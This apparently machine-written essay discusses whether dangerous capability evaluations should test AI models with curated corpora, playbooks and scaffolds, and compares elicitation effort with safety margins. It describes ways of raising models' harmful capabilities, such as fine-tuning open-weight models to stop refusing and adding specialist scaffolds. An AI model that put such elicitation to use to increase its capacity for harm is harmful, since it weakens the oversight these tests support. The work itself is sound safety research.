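# Should dangerous capability evaluations include curated retrieval corpora and domain scaffolding?

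## What these evaluations test, and what can be added to a model

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and some bring in government institutes or outside specialists to run more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, lists four fields of concern: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Its criteria for severe harm include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

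Testers usually run the model alone, or inside general-purpose software that lets it take actions. They could also give it material made for the field being tested, such as documents that specialists have selected and cleaned, written guidance, or purpose-built tools. The model may score higher with this material, and it is not obvious which score should count.

Part of the difficulty is that these evaluations must measure more than skill. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens some real constraint on a path to harm. An evaluation therefore has to measure how much risk the model adds beyond the tools a particular actor already has. Musheno also notes that a model's performance varies a good deal with its prompts, tools and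 surrounding software, and with the user's time and expertise.

### What hangs on a score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, and to have safeguards in place even during development if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind (2024) based its framework on "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and planned to test often enough to have warning before a model reaches one. Google DeepMind (2025) later added explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable.

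Anthropic had perhaps the plainest rule. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on risk reports and their outside review. GovAI adds that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

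The thresholds are descriptions in words. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical threats, for example, describes a model that gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. Nobody can measure that directly, so testers build tasks that stand in for it and decide in advance what level of performance would suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI uses some tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but it does not treat a high score as proof that the model has. The company then looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour and more expensive outside evaluations, and makes an overall judgement.

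*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early Anthropic rule under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Suppose a model passes eight of 20 tasks on its own and eleven when it has good reference documents. Under this rule, the same model would meet the threshold only when it has the documents.

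A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. This work is called elicitation, and testing that understates a model's abilities is called under-elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do, and it adds safety margins to allow for improvements the testers did not try. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on elicitation, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models ties the elicitation effort to what realistic attackers could manage.

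OpenAI also assumes in its thresholds that the model has some help. The top tier for cyberattacks in its governance framework concerns a "tool-augmented model". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated its model Astra as the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It judged that, "with the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold therefore concerns effective capability, meaning what a model can do with the material and tools it has. Whoever sets up the test has to decide which tools are the right ones.

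### Four set-ups for one task

A harmless task shows what that choice involves. Say a museum technician has a chart recorder from the 1970s, which draws a changing voltage as an ink line on moving paper. The maker closed decades ago. Twenty minutes after the technician switches the recorder on, the pen starts to drift even though the input is steady. The service manual, which survives in a few scanned copies, traces this symptom to one component and gives the voltage a working machine shows at a nearby test point.

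In the simplest test, the bare model is given the technician's description as text and answers it. A strong model can work out that a fault appearing as the machine warms up is probably in a heat-sensitive part, and it can list the parts that most often cause such faults. It is unlikely to know which of them is the weak spot in this particular recorder unless the manual was in its training data.

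A harness, or scaffold, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can act, look at the result and act again. A generic harness is made for any task. With one, the model can plot the technician's readings, check how closely the drift follows the temperature inside the case, and ask for another measurement. This makes the diagnosis more precise, but the model still doesn't have the manual.

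If the manual is online as ordinary text, the model may well find it through open web search, leaving little to add. If the only copy is a set of page images on a collector's site, a search may instead return an old forum thread and the manual for a later recorder with a different circuit. That manual could mislead the model because it looks right.

Domain material means curated document collections, written guidance, reference wikis, and purpose-built harnesses and tools. With it, someone has already found the information the model needs. The harness now includes a folder with the right manual as clean text, the manufacturer's service bulletins, a page of advice on tracing drift faults, and a small program that looks up replacement parts. The model can open the relevant page, ask for the voltage at the test point, and name the faulty component.

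Lift is the model's score with the added material minus the same model's score without it. It depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the bare model, lift includes gains that a generic harness and a web search would have produced anyway, but if the baseline already has a harness with search, lift includes only the gains from correcting what the search missed or the model misread. Lift also differs from human uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the resources they already had. The added material may greatly improve the model's score without helping a technician who already owns the manual it contains.

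### Retrieval, playbooks, tools and fine-tuning

If the folder holds thousands of pages, the software has to pick out the few that matter. This is retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG.

It begins with an index. The software cuts the documents into passages and, in one common method, runs each passage through a small neural network that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers. The network gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The technician's question is the query, and it goes through the same network. The software then compares the query's list *q* with each passage's list *p*, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

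sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software ranks the passages by this number and copies the top few into the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers.

Any of these steps can go wrong. A bad scan may not be indexed as readable text, or the software may split a table of voltages. The technician may write that the pen wanders where the manual uses the term "zero drift". The later recorder's manual may rank higher than the right one. Curation mostly helps at the start, by making sure the right pages are present and legible and leaving out misleading ones. In a harness, the model can also write its own queries and try again when the first results look poor, which makes up for some of the other failures.

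An older form of retrieval worked inside the network. Davidson and colleagues describe RETRO, a 2021 system with a database of short text sequences. To predict each token (a word or piece of a word), RETRO compared the current text with the stored sequences and drew on the closest matches. Adding this to an already trained model took extra training, using less than 3.3% of the original training computation, and raised running costs by less than 10%. Placing passages in the prompt requires no extra training.

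A playbook, or skill, is written step-by-step guidance for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, which the model reads as it works. For the recorder, the steps might include checking the power supply before the reference circuit and warming one component at a time. Unlike a manual, which has the facts about one machine, a playbook describes a way of working that applies to many. Benchmarks such as SkillsBench try to measure what this guidance adds. A tool lets the model do something it could not do by writing text, such as query a parts database or read a voltmeter.

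Fine-tuning trains a model further, usually on much less data than the original training used, and changes its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. Documents, playbooks and tools do not change the weights, so a user with only ordinary access to a model can often supply them. Fine-tuning requires either access to the weights or a developer that offers it as a service.

The phrase "fine-tuned wiki" obscures this distinction because it can mean two things. It can mean a wiki that its editors have revised, perhaps over many rounds of testing, until a model uses it well. The improvement is then in the text, so the editors can give the same wiki to another model. The phrase can also mean a model trained on the wiki's contents. Training changes the weights and produces a new model, which may answer from the wiki's material without access to the wiki, so a result about the revised wiki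 is weak evidence about the trained model, and vice versa.

### How much an addition is worth

The survey by Davidson and colleagues was an early attempt to compare such additions with one another. They called them post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and sorted them into five types:

- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser;
- prompting, for example with solved examples or a request to think step by step;
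- scaffolding, the programs that structure a model's reasoning or turn it into an agent;
- solution choice, which means generating many answers and picking one;
- data, meaning more or better material for fine-tuning.

This scheme has no separate category for curated corpora. Retrieval falls under tools, and cleaned document collections appear only as training data.

Different enhancements help on different tests, and a ten-point improvement on a mathematics test is hard to compare with one on a quiz. The survey's common measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to give the same improvement. If a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need an estimated *C*′ to reach the same score, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

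In RETRO, for example, a model with 172 million parameters (adjustable weights) and retrieval did better on Wikitext103, a test of text prediction, than a model with 7.5 billion parameters and no retrieval. Both were trained on 420 billion tokens, so training computation was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the larger model used about 43 times as much. The survey therefore puts the gain at 43 or more. Two similar comparisons on another dataset, C4, gave gains of 8 and 17, while two further tests showed almost no gain. Presumably retrieval helps most when the database contains something close to what the test requires.

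The gains were also uneven in the other cases. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use several tools, beat a model trained with more than 20 times as much computation on factual, mathematical and date questions. It was no better at translation, although one of its tools was a translation system. Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, comes closest to the second kind of fine-tuned wiki. Its gain was above 67 on two hard benchmarks and about 5 on two easier ones, and the extra training used about a tenth as much computation as the original training.

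Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the work, published a summary under the same title. Its headline claim is that some enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, at less than 1% of the cost. That range is approximate. The body of the summary gives 5 to 30 as typical, and the paper reports that most of the enhancements exceeded 5 and a good number exceeded 20. The cost figure covers the one-time computation for fine-tuning but not human labour. Some of the techniques also made each use of the model about a hundred times more expensive.

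There are stronger reasons for caution than the rounding. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, which may come from tests chosen to make the methods look good. A large gain can also mean that extra training does little for a given task, as the chart recorder example shows. If the manual is absent from the training data, a model trained with a thousand times the computation may still not know the voltage at the test point. The folder's compute-equivalent gain would then be enormous, or undefined, because the model could look up one number. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure loses its meaning where no bare model could do the task, so they give no figure for many of the agents they cover.

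These findings also come from models of 2023 and earlier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the enhancements in such estimates date from 2022 and 2023, and cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. A 2026 model with nothing added already does some of what testers had to add in 2023. For example, asking for step-by-step reasoning was a prompting trick in the survey, worth a gain of about 9 on its better benchmarks, and OpenAI later trained its model o1 to reason that way by default. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because these models also spend longer on each answer. Training can build in a way of working like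 this one, but a model can learn the contents of a manual in training only if the manual is in the data.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that testers use the best available enhancements in dangerous capability evaluations and treat the result as a lower bound. They also recommended keeping a buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the capability levels that cause concern. A developer that monitors how customers use and modify its model, and can step in, might need fewer enhancements and a smaller buffer. The advice leaves open whether "best available" includes a document collection that nobody has yet put together.

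## The case for testing models with domain material

If a model fails to diagnose the chart recorder without the manual, the testers still don't know how it would do with the manual. People who favour fuller testing base their argument on this gap.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that test results give a lower bound on what a model can do, and that no amount of further testing of this kind can give an upper bound. When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much. They learn much less when it fails, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. Further training, a new scaffold or a new way of using the model might turn the failure into a success.

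Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The example concerns a scaffold, so it is not evidence about document collections. It is also from 2024, and Barnett and Thiergart think that later models may depend less on scaffolds.

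They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task might learn the missing pieces as it works. This part of the argument applies most directly to domain material, since a model can learn from manuals and playbooks in this way.

### The premises

A lower bound doesn't tell testers what to add. The argument for adding domain material needs three premises:

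1. Some of the people who use a model will give it domain material.
2. The material will raise the model's effective capability.
3. A decision about a danger threshold should rest on what the model can do in those people's hands.

If these hold, a test without the material measures the wrong thing, and the evaluation should include it.

Whether people will add the material is an empirical question, and the answer depends on who they are, as discussed in the section on matching the test to a particular attacker. How much the material helps is also an empirical question, and the sections on retrieval, playbooks and harnesses review the evidence. Choosing what to base a threshold decision on is mostly a policy judgement. OpenAI has already accepted something like the third premise by writing its top cyber threshold for a "tool-augmented model". But that judgement rests on the assumption that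 a higher score means more danger, which needs its own evidence. Someone could also accept all three premises and still prefer a plain test with a safety margin.

### The debate over the most capable version

Most of the published argument is about fine-tuning and scaffolds, and the case for domain material extends it. The fullest public exchange followed Steven Adler's 2025 essay, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. Adler, who according to Lawfare previously led dangerous capability testing at OpenAI, wanted companies to train versions of their models for specific dangerous fields and test how capable they become. Without these versions, Adler wrote, companies "are underestimating the risks their models could pose".

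According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and there was limited evidence that it was carrying them out. A forum summary of the company's original policy, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, describes a commitment to fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities, then test it with and without its safeguards.

One commenter, who had been on a team that helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning colleagues that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. The colleagues agreed and said they would use weaker methods for the time being. Almost three years later, the commenter was surprised and sad that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm.

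Another reply to the essay argued that when a company releases a model, the most capable version "has not yet been created". The commenter wrote that scaffolds matter as well as fine-tuning, and that other people build them after release. If so, even a company that did everything Adler asked would not test the most capable version. Adler largely agreed, but answered that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

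That answer requires less of companies and is easier to defend. A company can't test a model with a document collection that somebody will compile next year, but if it has already built a collection for its own researchers or for customers in some field, it can hardly object that the material doesn't exist.

### Open weights and weaker models

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it and withdraw access if a new technique makes it more dangerous. A developer that releases the weights can slow their spread by halting downloads but cannot undo the release, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The institute calls worst-case testing, with adversarial fine-tuning, a crucial step before release.

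Most people who download a model will never try this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and says the concern is highly motivated actors. But the work only has to be done once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a skilled team can modify a model and republish it for people who could not have modified it themselves. A document collection can spread in the same way.

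They conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it performs as released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, similarly argues that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

Both statements are mainly about changing the weights. Data filtering provides a more direct reason to test with documents. Some developers filter hazardous material out of their training data so that the model never learns it. Thinking Machines, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, explains that this might work in biology because much of the knowledge consists of specific findings that a model gets from particular documents and may not be able to reason its way to. Tse and colleagues rate filtering as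 one of the most durable defences available, but warn that it does not stop a model from using information that retrieval supplies later. If the protection depends on what the model doesn't know, a test without documents measures the filter only under the conditions where it works best.

Weaker models raise a related worry, because their low scores can lead to less scrutiny. Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation for open releases well below the frontier. A good set of documents could change the decision about a model that falls just short of a threshold, but not about one that already meets it unaided. The worry now applies to capable models, since the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

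To decide whether to release its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations, and fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests. The variants gave no new help on the dangerous tasks, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. In its account, the company does not mention any collections of domain documents.

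That omission may matter less than it seems, because the comparison between Inkling and other open models remains valid if the same documents would help them all about equally. Domain material would change the conclusion if it helped Inkling much more than the others. It would also matter if it raised the whole group above an absolute threshold, a danger that a comparison with other open models can't reveal.

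### What happened when a developer tried

OpenAI ran a test much like the one Adler wanted. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open gpt-oss models, to do as well as it could in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The biology version had a web browser and biology data, and the cybersecurity version practised on security exercises with a terminal and a browser.

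Scores rose substantially on many biology tests. Most of the improvement came from the browser and from training the model to stop refusing, so only part of it resembles what domain material might add. On all but one of the internal biology tests, the specialised version still scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed under its High threshold.

In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. The improvement on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no version matched o3. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, or gave up too soon on approaches that were working, and had little to do with security knowledge.

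These results count against assuming that more material generally makes a model more capable. Material helps when missing information limits the model, but a model that abandons promising work will gain little from better material. However, the tested model was from 2025, and a later open model that no longer makes such mistakes might gain more from the same material.

Wallace and colleagues also say that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their scaffolds were simple, they did not use some specialist software that might have helped, and their data covered the two fields incompletely. Supporters of fuller testing can reasonably cite these gaps, but their case is a little weaker because such an expensive attempt changed the cybersecurity results so little.

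### Evidence from published evaluations

Supporters can also point out that researchers often test models well behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It compared the models using Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the main model was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag grew by roughly four points a year.

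The size of the gap is uncertain. Most papers don't give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed one six months before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Their findings on set-ups are closer to the present question. Among papers whose full text they could read, only 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on, and only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to tools. To illustrate the possible effect of such choices, they lowered a software benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps, such as using a weaker model, reducing reasoning and removing tools. Six of the steps are estimates, and the three based on direct measurements also involve a change of model, so the total drop is not a measured loss from poor elicitation.

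Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They reran none of the evaluations, and researchers may have used tools without mentioning them in their papers. Developers also test their own newest models, so a gap that comes from testing old models does not apply to dangerous capability evaluations. The study does show how easily a score can be reported without its test conditions. A reader who sees that "AI" failed a task often can't tell whether the model had tools, let alone good documents.

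### The objection that nobody can try everything

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a largely approving commentary, states the main practical objection, which is that no small team, however skilled, can draw out a model's abilities "the same way the internet inevitably will after deployment". Testers might spend months on one document collection, and somebody might publish a better one a week later.

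Holders of the view reply that an incomplete attempt is still closer to the truth than none. There is a simple argument for this. Let *c*(*s*) be the model's score in set-up *s*, let *U* be all the set-ups that users will eventually try, and let *T* be the ones the testers try. If every set-up in *T* is also in *U*, then

max *c*(*s*) over *T* ≤ max *c*(*s*) over *U*

Adding another set-up to *T* can raise the left side or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it above the right side. The testers' estimate therefore gets closer to the true maximum or stays the same.

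The argument holds only if testers keep the best score from any set-up, because bad material, such as the wrong manual, can lower a score. They also need enough runs that the best score isn't just luck. Most importantly, the relevant users must be likely to have the added set-up themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A result obtained with such data may be a fair estimate of what a specialist team could do with the model, but far too high for a beginner.

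Barnett and Thiergart suggest that, for misuse, testers need only outdo the attackers at getting dangerous performance out of the model, which is a better standard than completeness. They think testers can probably do this against amateurs but perhaps not against states, and they note that attackers who have the weights are on nearly the same footing as testers. A tester could leave out many possible document collections and still meet this standard. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research proposals likewise asked for tests that aim at reliable upper bounds "within available budgets", which is a much more modest goal than finding everything a model could do.

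So the reply is right about measurement but weaker as advice about decisions. A low score with specialist documents sounds more reassuring than a low score without them, and a company might respond by leaving a smaller safety margin for methods it didn't test. If it reduces the margin by more than the estimate has improved, the fuller test has left it worse off. Barnett and Thiergart warn of this kind of false security. They want outside auditors to have the best scaffolds and access to fine-tuning, but they also want much more conservative limits and don't think test results should be the main basis for policy.

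Open Philanthropy also asked which later improvements should make a developer test a model again. For a hosted model, a new document collection could prompt a retest, and the developer could then restrict access. If the weights are already public, a retest comes too late to change the decision to release them.

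## The case for a plain set-up and a safety margin

A company can accept that users will eventually get more out of a model than its testers did, and still see no reason to build document collections for its tests. It could test every model in the same simple set-up and add a safety margin for whatever it didn't try, as OpenAI already does to some extent. People who prefer this approach can agree with Barnett and Thiergart that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. They would rather adjust the result of a cheap, repeatable test than try to measure a model's maximum capability, which nobody can do.

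### What a common set-up makes possible

Suppose two companies test their models on fault diagnosis, and one has a better folder of manuals. Its model scores 70% and the other company's scores 55%. A reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model. If testers improve the folder between one model and the next, the better curation will also look like a more capable model. A good enough folder may even hide real differences between models, because any model that can open the right page and copy out a voltage will pass. A folder can also contain the answers, which is why SkillsBench checks its playbooks for leaks.

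In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chose a plain set-up so that it could compare models. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model can complete with 80% reliability. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Every model gets a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

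Because the conditions stay the same, AISI can fit a trend to the results. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above the trend. It would be very hard to estimate a doubling time from tests in which each model had its own tools and documents.

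Giving open and closed models the same evaluations has a similar benefit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use the gap to judge how long it has before a capability that companies now control becomes freely available.

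AISI acknowledges that its capped set-up "understates what frontier models can do". It accepts this because, without the cap, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. For its cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks that even more would help. To find out what models could do at their best, AISI (2024) also gave them a purpose-built scaffold for the harder security exercises in its early tests, with the specialist tools that human competitors use.

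To compare models, testers need to use the same set-up for each one, but it doesn't have to be plain. They could give every model the same unchanging folder of documents and compare the results just as well, provided the folder didn't make the tasks too easy. A plain set-up is still more practical in one way, because outsiders can reproduce it without documents that the testers may be unable to share.

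A more serious problem with the plain set-up is that it understates some models' capabilities more than others'. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a budget that was right for an older model may be too small for a newer one. In a separate study of test budgets, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The effect of providing documents could also vary between models, but the direction is less clear. A newer model may make better use of a folder of documents, or it may already have learned its contents in training.

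A fixed test can also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the cap. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the hardest cyber range AISI has built. An allowance in percentage points has no meaning when a model gets everything right.

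According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI now tests frontier models at several compute budgets because it thinks of capability as "a curve over compute". Results at a low budget can be compared with earlier ones, while higher budgets show what the low one misses. Testers could likewise publish a model's score with curated documents alongside its score in the plain set-up.

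### How METR estimated a margin

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked out a safety margin in some detail in its example protocol for models that could do harm by acting on their own (METR, 2024). Testers run a model on a set of tasks, combine the results into one score, adjust the score for improvements that might follow, and compare the adjusted score with a threshold. The adjustment depends on what the company plans to do. A company that plans to release a model's weights has to allow for fine-tuning by other people, while one that plans to train a larger model has to allow for the effects of scale.

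For this to work, the testers need a scale on which an allowance means roughly the same thing for weak and strong models. Percentages don't provide one, because a model that scores 95% can't gain another ten points. METR therefore sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. The first level covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long. Adding up the model's average success rate on each level gives a total *L*, which METR converts into a horizon *H* in hours:

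*H* = 4^*L* / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on every task in the first level, then on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks in the next four, and on none in the last two. This gives *L* = 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. On this scale, adding a safety margin of half a level always doubles the horizon, here to 3.4 hours. A company with a three-hour threshold would therefore treat this model as exceeding it, even though the measured horizon is well below three hours.

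METR's accompanying guidelines cover how much effort testers should make before they add the allowance. The aim is to estimate what a moderate amount of further work could achieve without making testers do all of it. METR tells testers to give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best available scaffold and tools, rather than test a bare model. It then asks them to work out why the model still fails.

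Some failures are "spurious", meaning they have an easy fix that would work for nearly any task. For example, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, or a bug may cut off its instructions. Testers should fix these failures or count the attempt as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. Testers should try to overcome these on a set of practice tasks, but accept any that remain in the final test. METR also describes trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task could cause trouble on another, and lets testers treat these as either spurious or real.

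METR counts a lack of domain knowledge, or of facts that matter only to a particular task, as a real failure. A model that can't diagnose the chart recorder because it has no manual would therefore fail the final test. The testers might have added reference documents while working on the practice tasks, since METR asks for a good-faith effort there, but the guidelines don't specifically require it. If they added none, the safety margin would have to cover whatever the manual could contribute.

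At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and believe their margin is large enough. Ideally, somebody checks these claims later by having another team try to get better results or by comparing the projected performance with what the model turns out to do. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

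To estimate roughly how large the margin should be, METR ran a companion experiment with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The experiment used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, estimation problems and difficult science questions. The main results for GPT-4 were as follows.

| Version of GPT-4 | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's post-training | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
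| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | METR's most advanced | 38% ± 6 |

The basic agent could only run commands and Python code. The most advanced one could also browse the web, edit files and look at images. It generated eight possible actions at each step and chose among them with a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR's own work on the agent added only eight points, which was not statistically significant.

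A tester who measures 30% with the basic agent, and wants to allow for someone else building a better one, could add METR's estimate of 8 points to get 38%. But a safety margin should also allow for the true gain being larger. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gain could be anywhere from about zero to about 16 points, and a cautious tester would add all 16 to get 46%. This range is only approximate, because both agents did the same tasks. A tester who had started with the version before post-training, which scored 5%, would have needed to add 33 points to reach 38%, so the right margin depends heavily on how much work has already gone into the model.

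METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. This is the best evidence here for a plain set-up. If the developer's ordinary training brings most of the improvement, a modest safety margin may cover the rest. METR also tried two more elaborate, publicly available agents, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic agent did with the same model.

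Still, these results are for models from 2023, and METR says its estimates could be too high or too low. It had partly selected tasks on which agents of this kind sometimes succeeded, which may exaggerate the differences between them. On the other hand, it left out some obvious techniques and could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's service. The tasks also weren't specifically about dangerous capabilities, and METR thought there might be more room for easy improvement in areas that OpenAI hadn't worked on. METR returned to the effect of harnesses in 2026 with newer models.

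A more basic limitation is that METR added tools, better prompts and a way to choose among actions, but no curated document collection or playbook. The eight points are therefore very weak evidence of what good domain material would add.

A safety margin based on one set of tasks can be far too small for another. Project Naptime's scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, but a tester who added the 16 points from METR's result to the original score would have expected about 21%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but a tester with only the first score could not have known how much the scaffold would raise it.

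So setting a margin requires an estimate of the lift, which only testing can supply. Testers could measure the lift for a few models and use the result to set an allowance for others, rather than run every model with every folder. But Barnett and Thiergart note that test results support statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, and that it is much less clear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. An estimate from server repairs may be a poor guide to biology, and one from 2023 a poor guide to a model from 2026. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring the lift, even if most evaluations leave the material out.

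One could try to avoid this by choosing a very large margin, which is reasonable for a weak model. METR suggested that a horizon below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely, even if the developer later scaled the model up fourfold. But the best current models complete security tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so this approach is little help with them. A margin large enough to cover a jump like Naptime's would put many models over their thresholds whether or not they were dangerous, and companies would face pressure to shrink it.

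METR also suggests that if a developer's team can't improve a model much in a month, that is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. METR adds that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress with agents may later make the improvement easy. This reasoning is a sensible basis for a safety margin, but a team that spent the month on prompts and tools has learned little about how much curated documents would help.

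### Sensitive documents and scarce experts

Building a curated collection of documents for a dangerous field could increase the risk that testers are trying to measure, because the collection could leak. It would help an attacker for the same reason it helps testers, which is that specialists have already found the relevant documents and removed the misleading ones. This can be true even if every document is public. A leaked collection would work with any model, and its owners couldn't get it back.

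Plain tests contain sensitive questions too, and METR mentions legal and ethical restrictions as one reason realistic tasks are hard to make. But a set of questions usually reveals less than a collection of documents made to help answer them.

Some evidence suggests that organisations involved in testing would find a curated collection hard to protect. The London security think tank RUSI (2026) studied how outside evaluators get access to frontier models. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes RUSI's central finding as a serious security problem in the evaluation process itself. Access varies enormously between countries and companies, and they have no common framework for granting it. This is only indirect evidence, because RUSI studied access to models rather than documents, but many of the same organisations would presumably have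 to store and share the collection.

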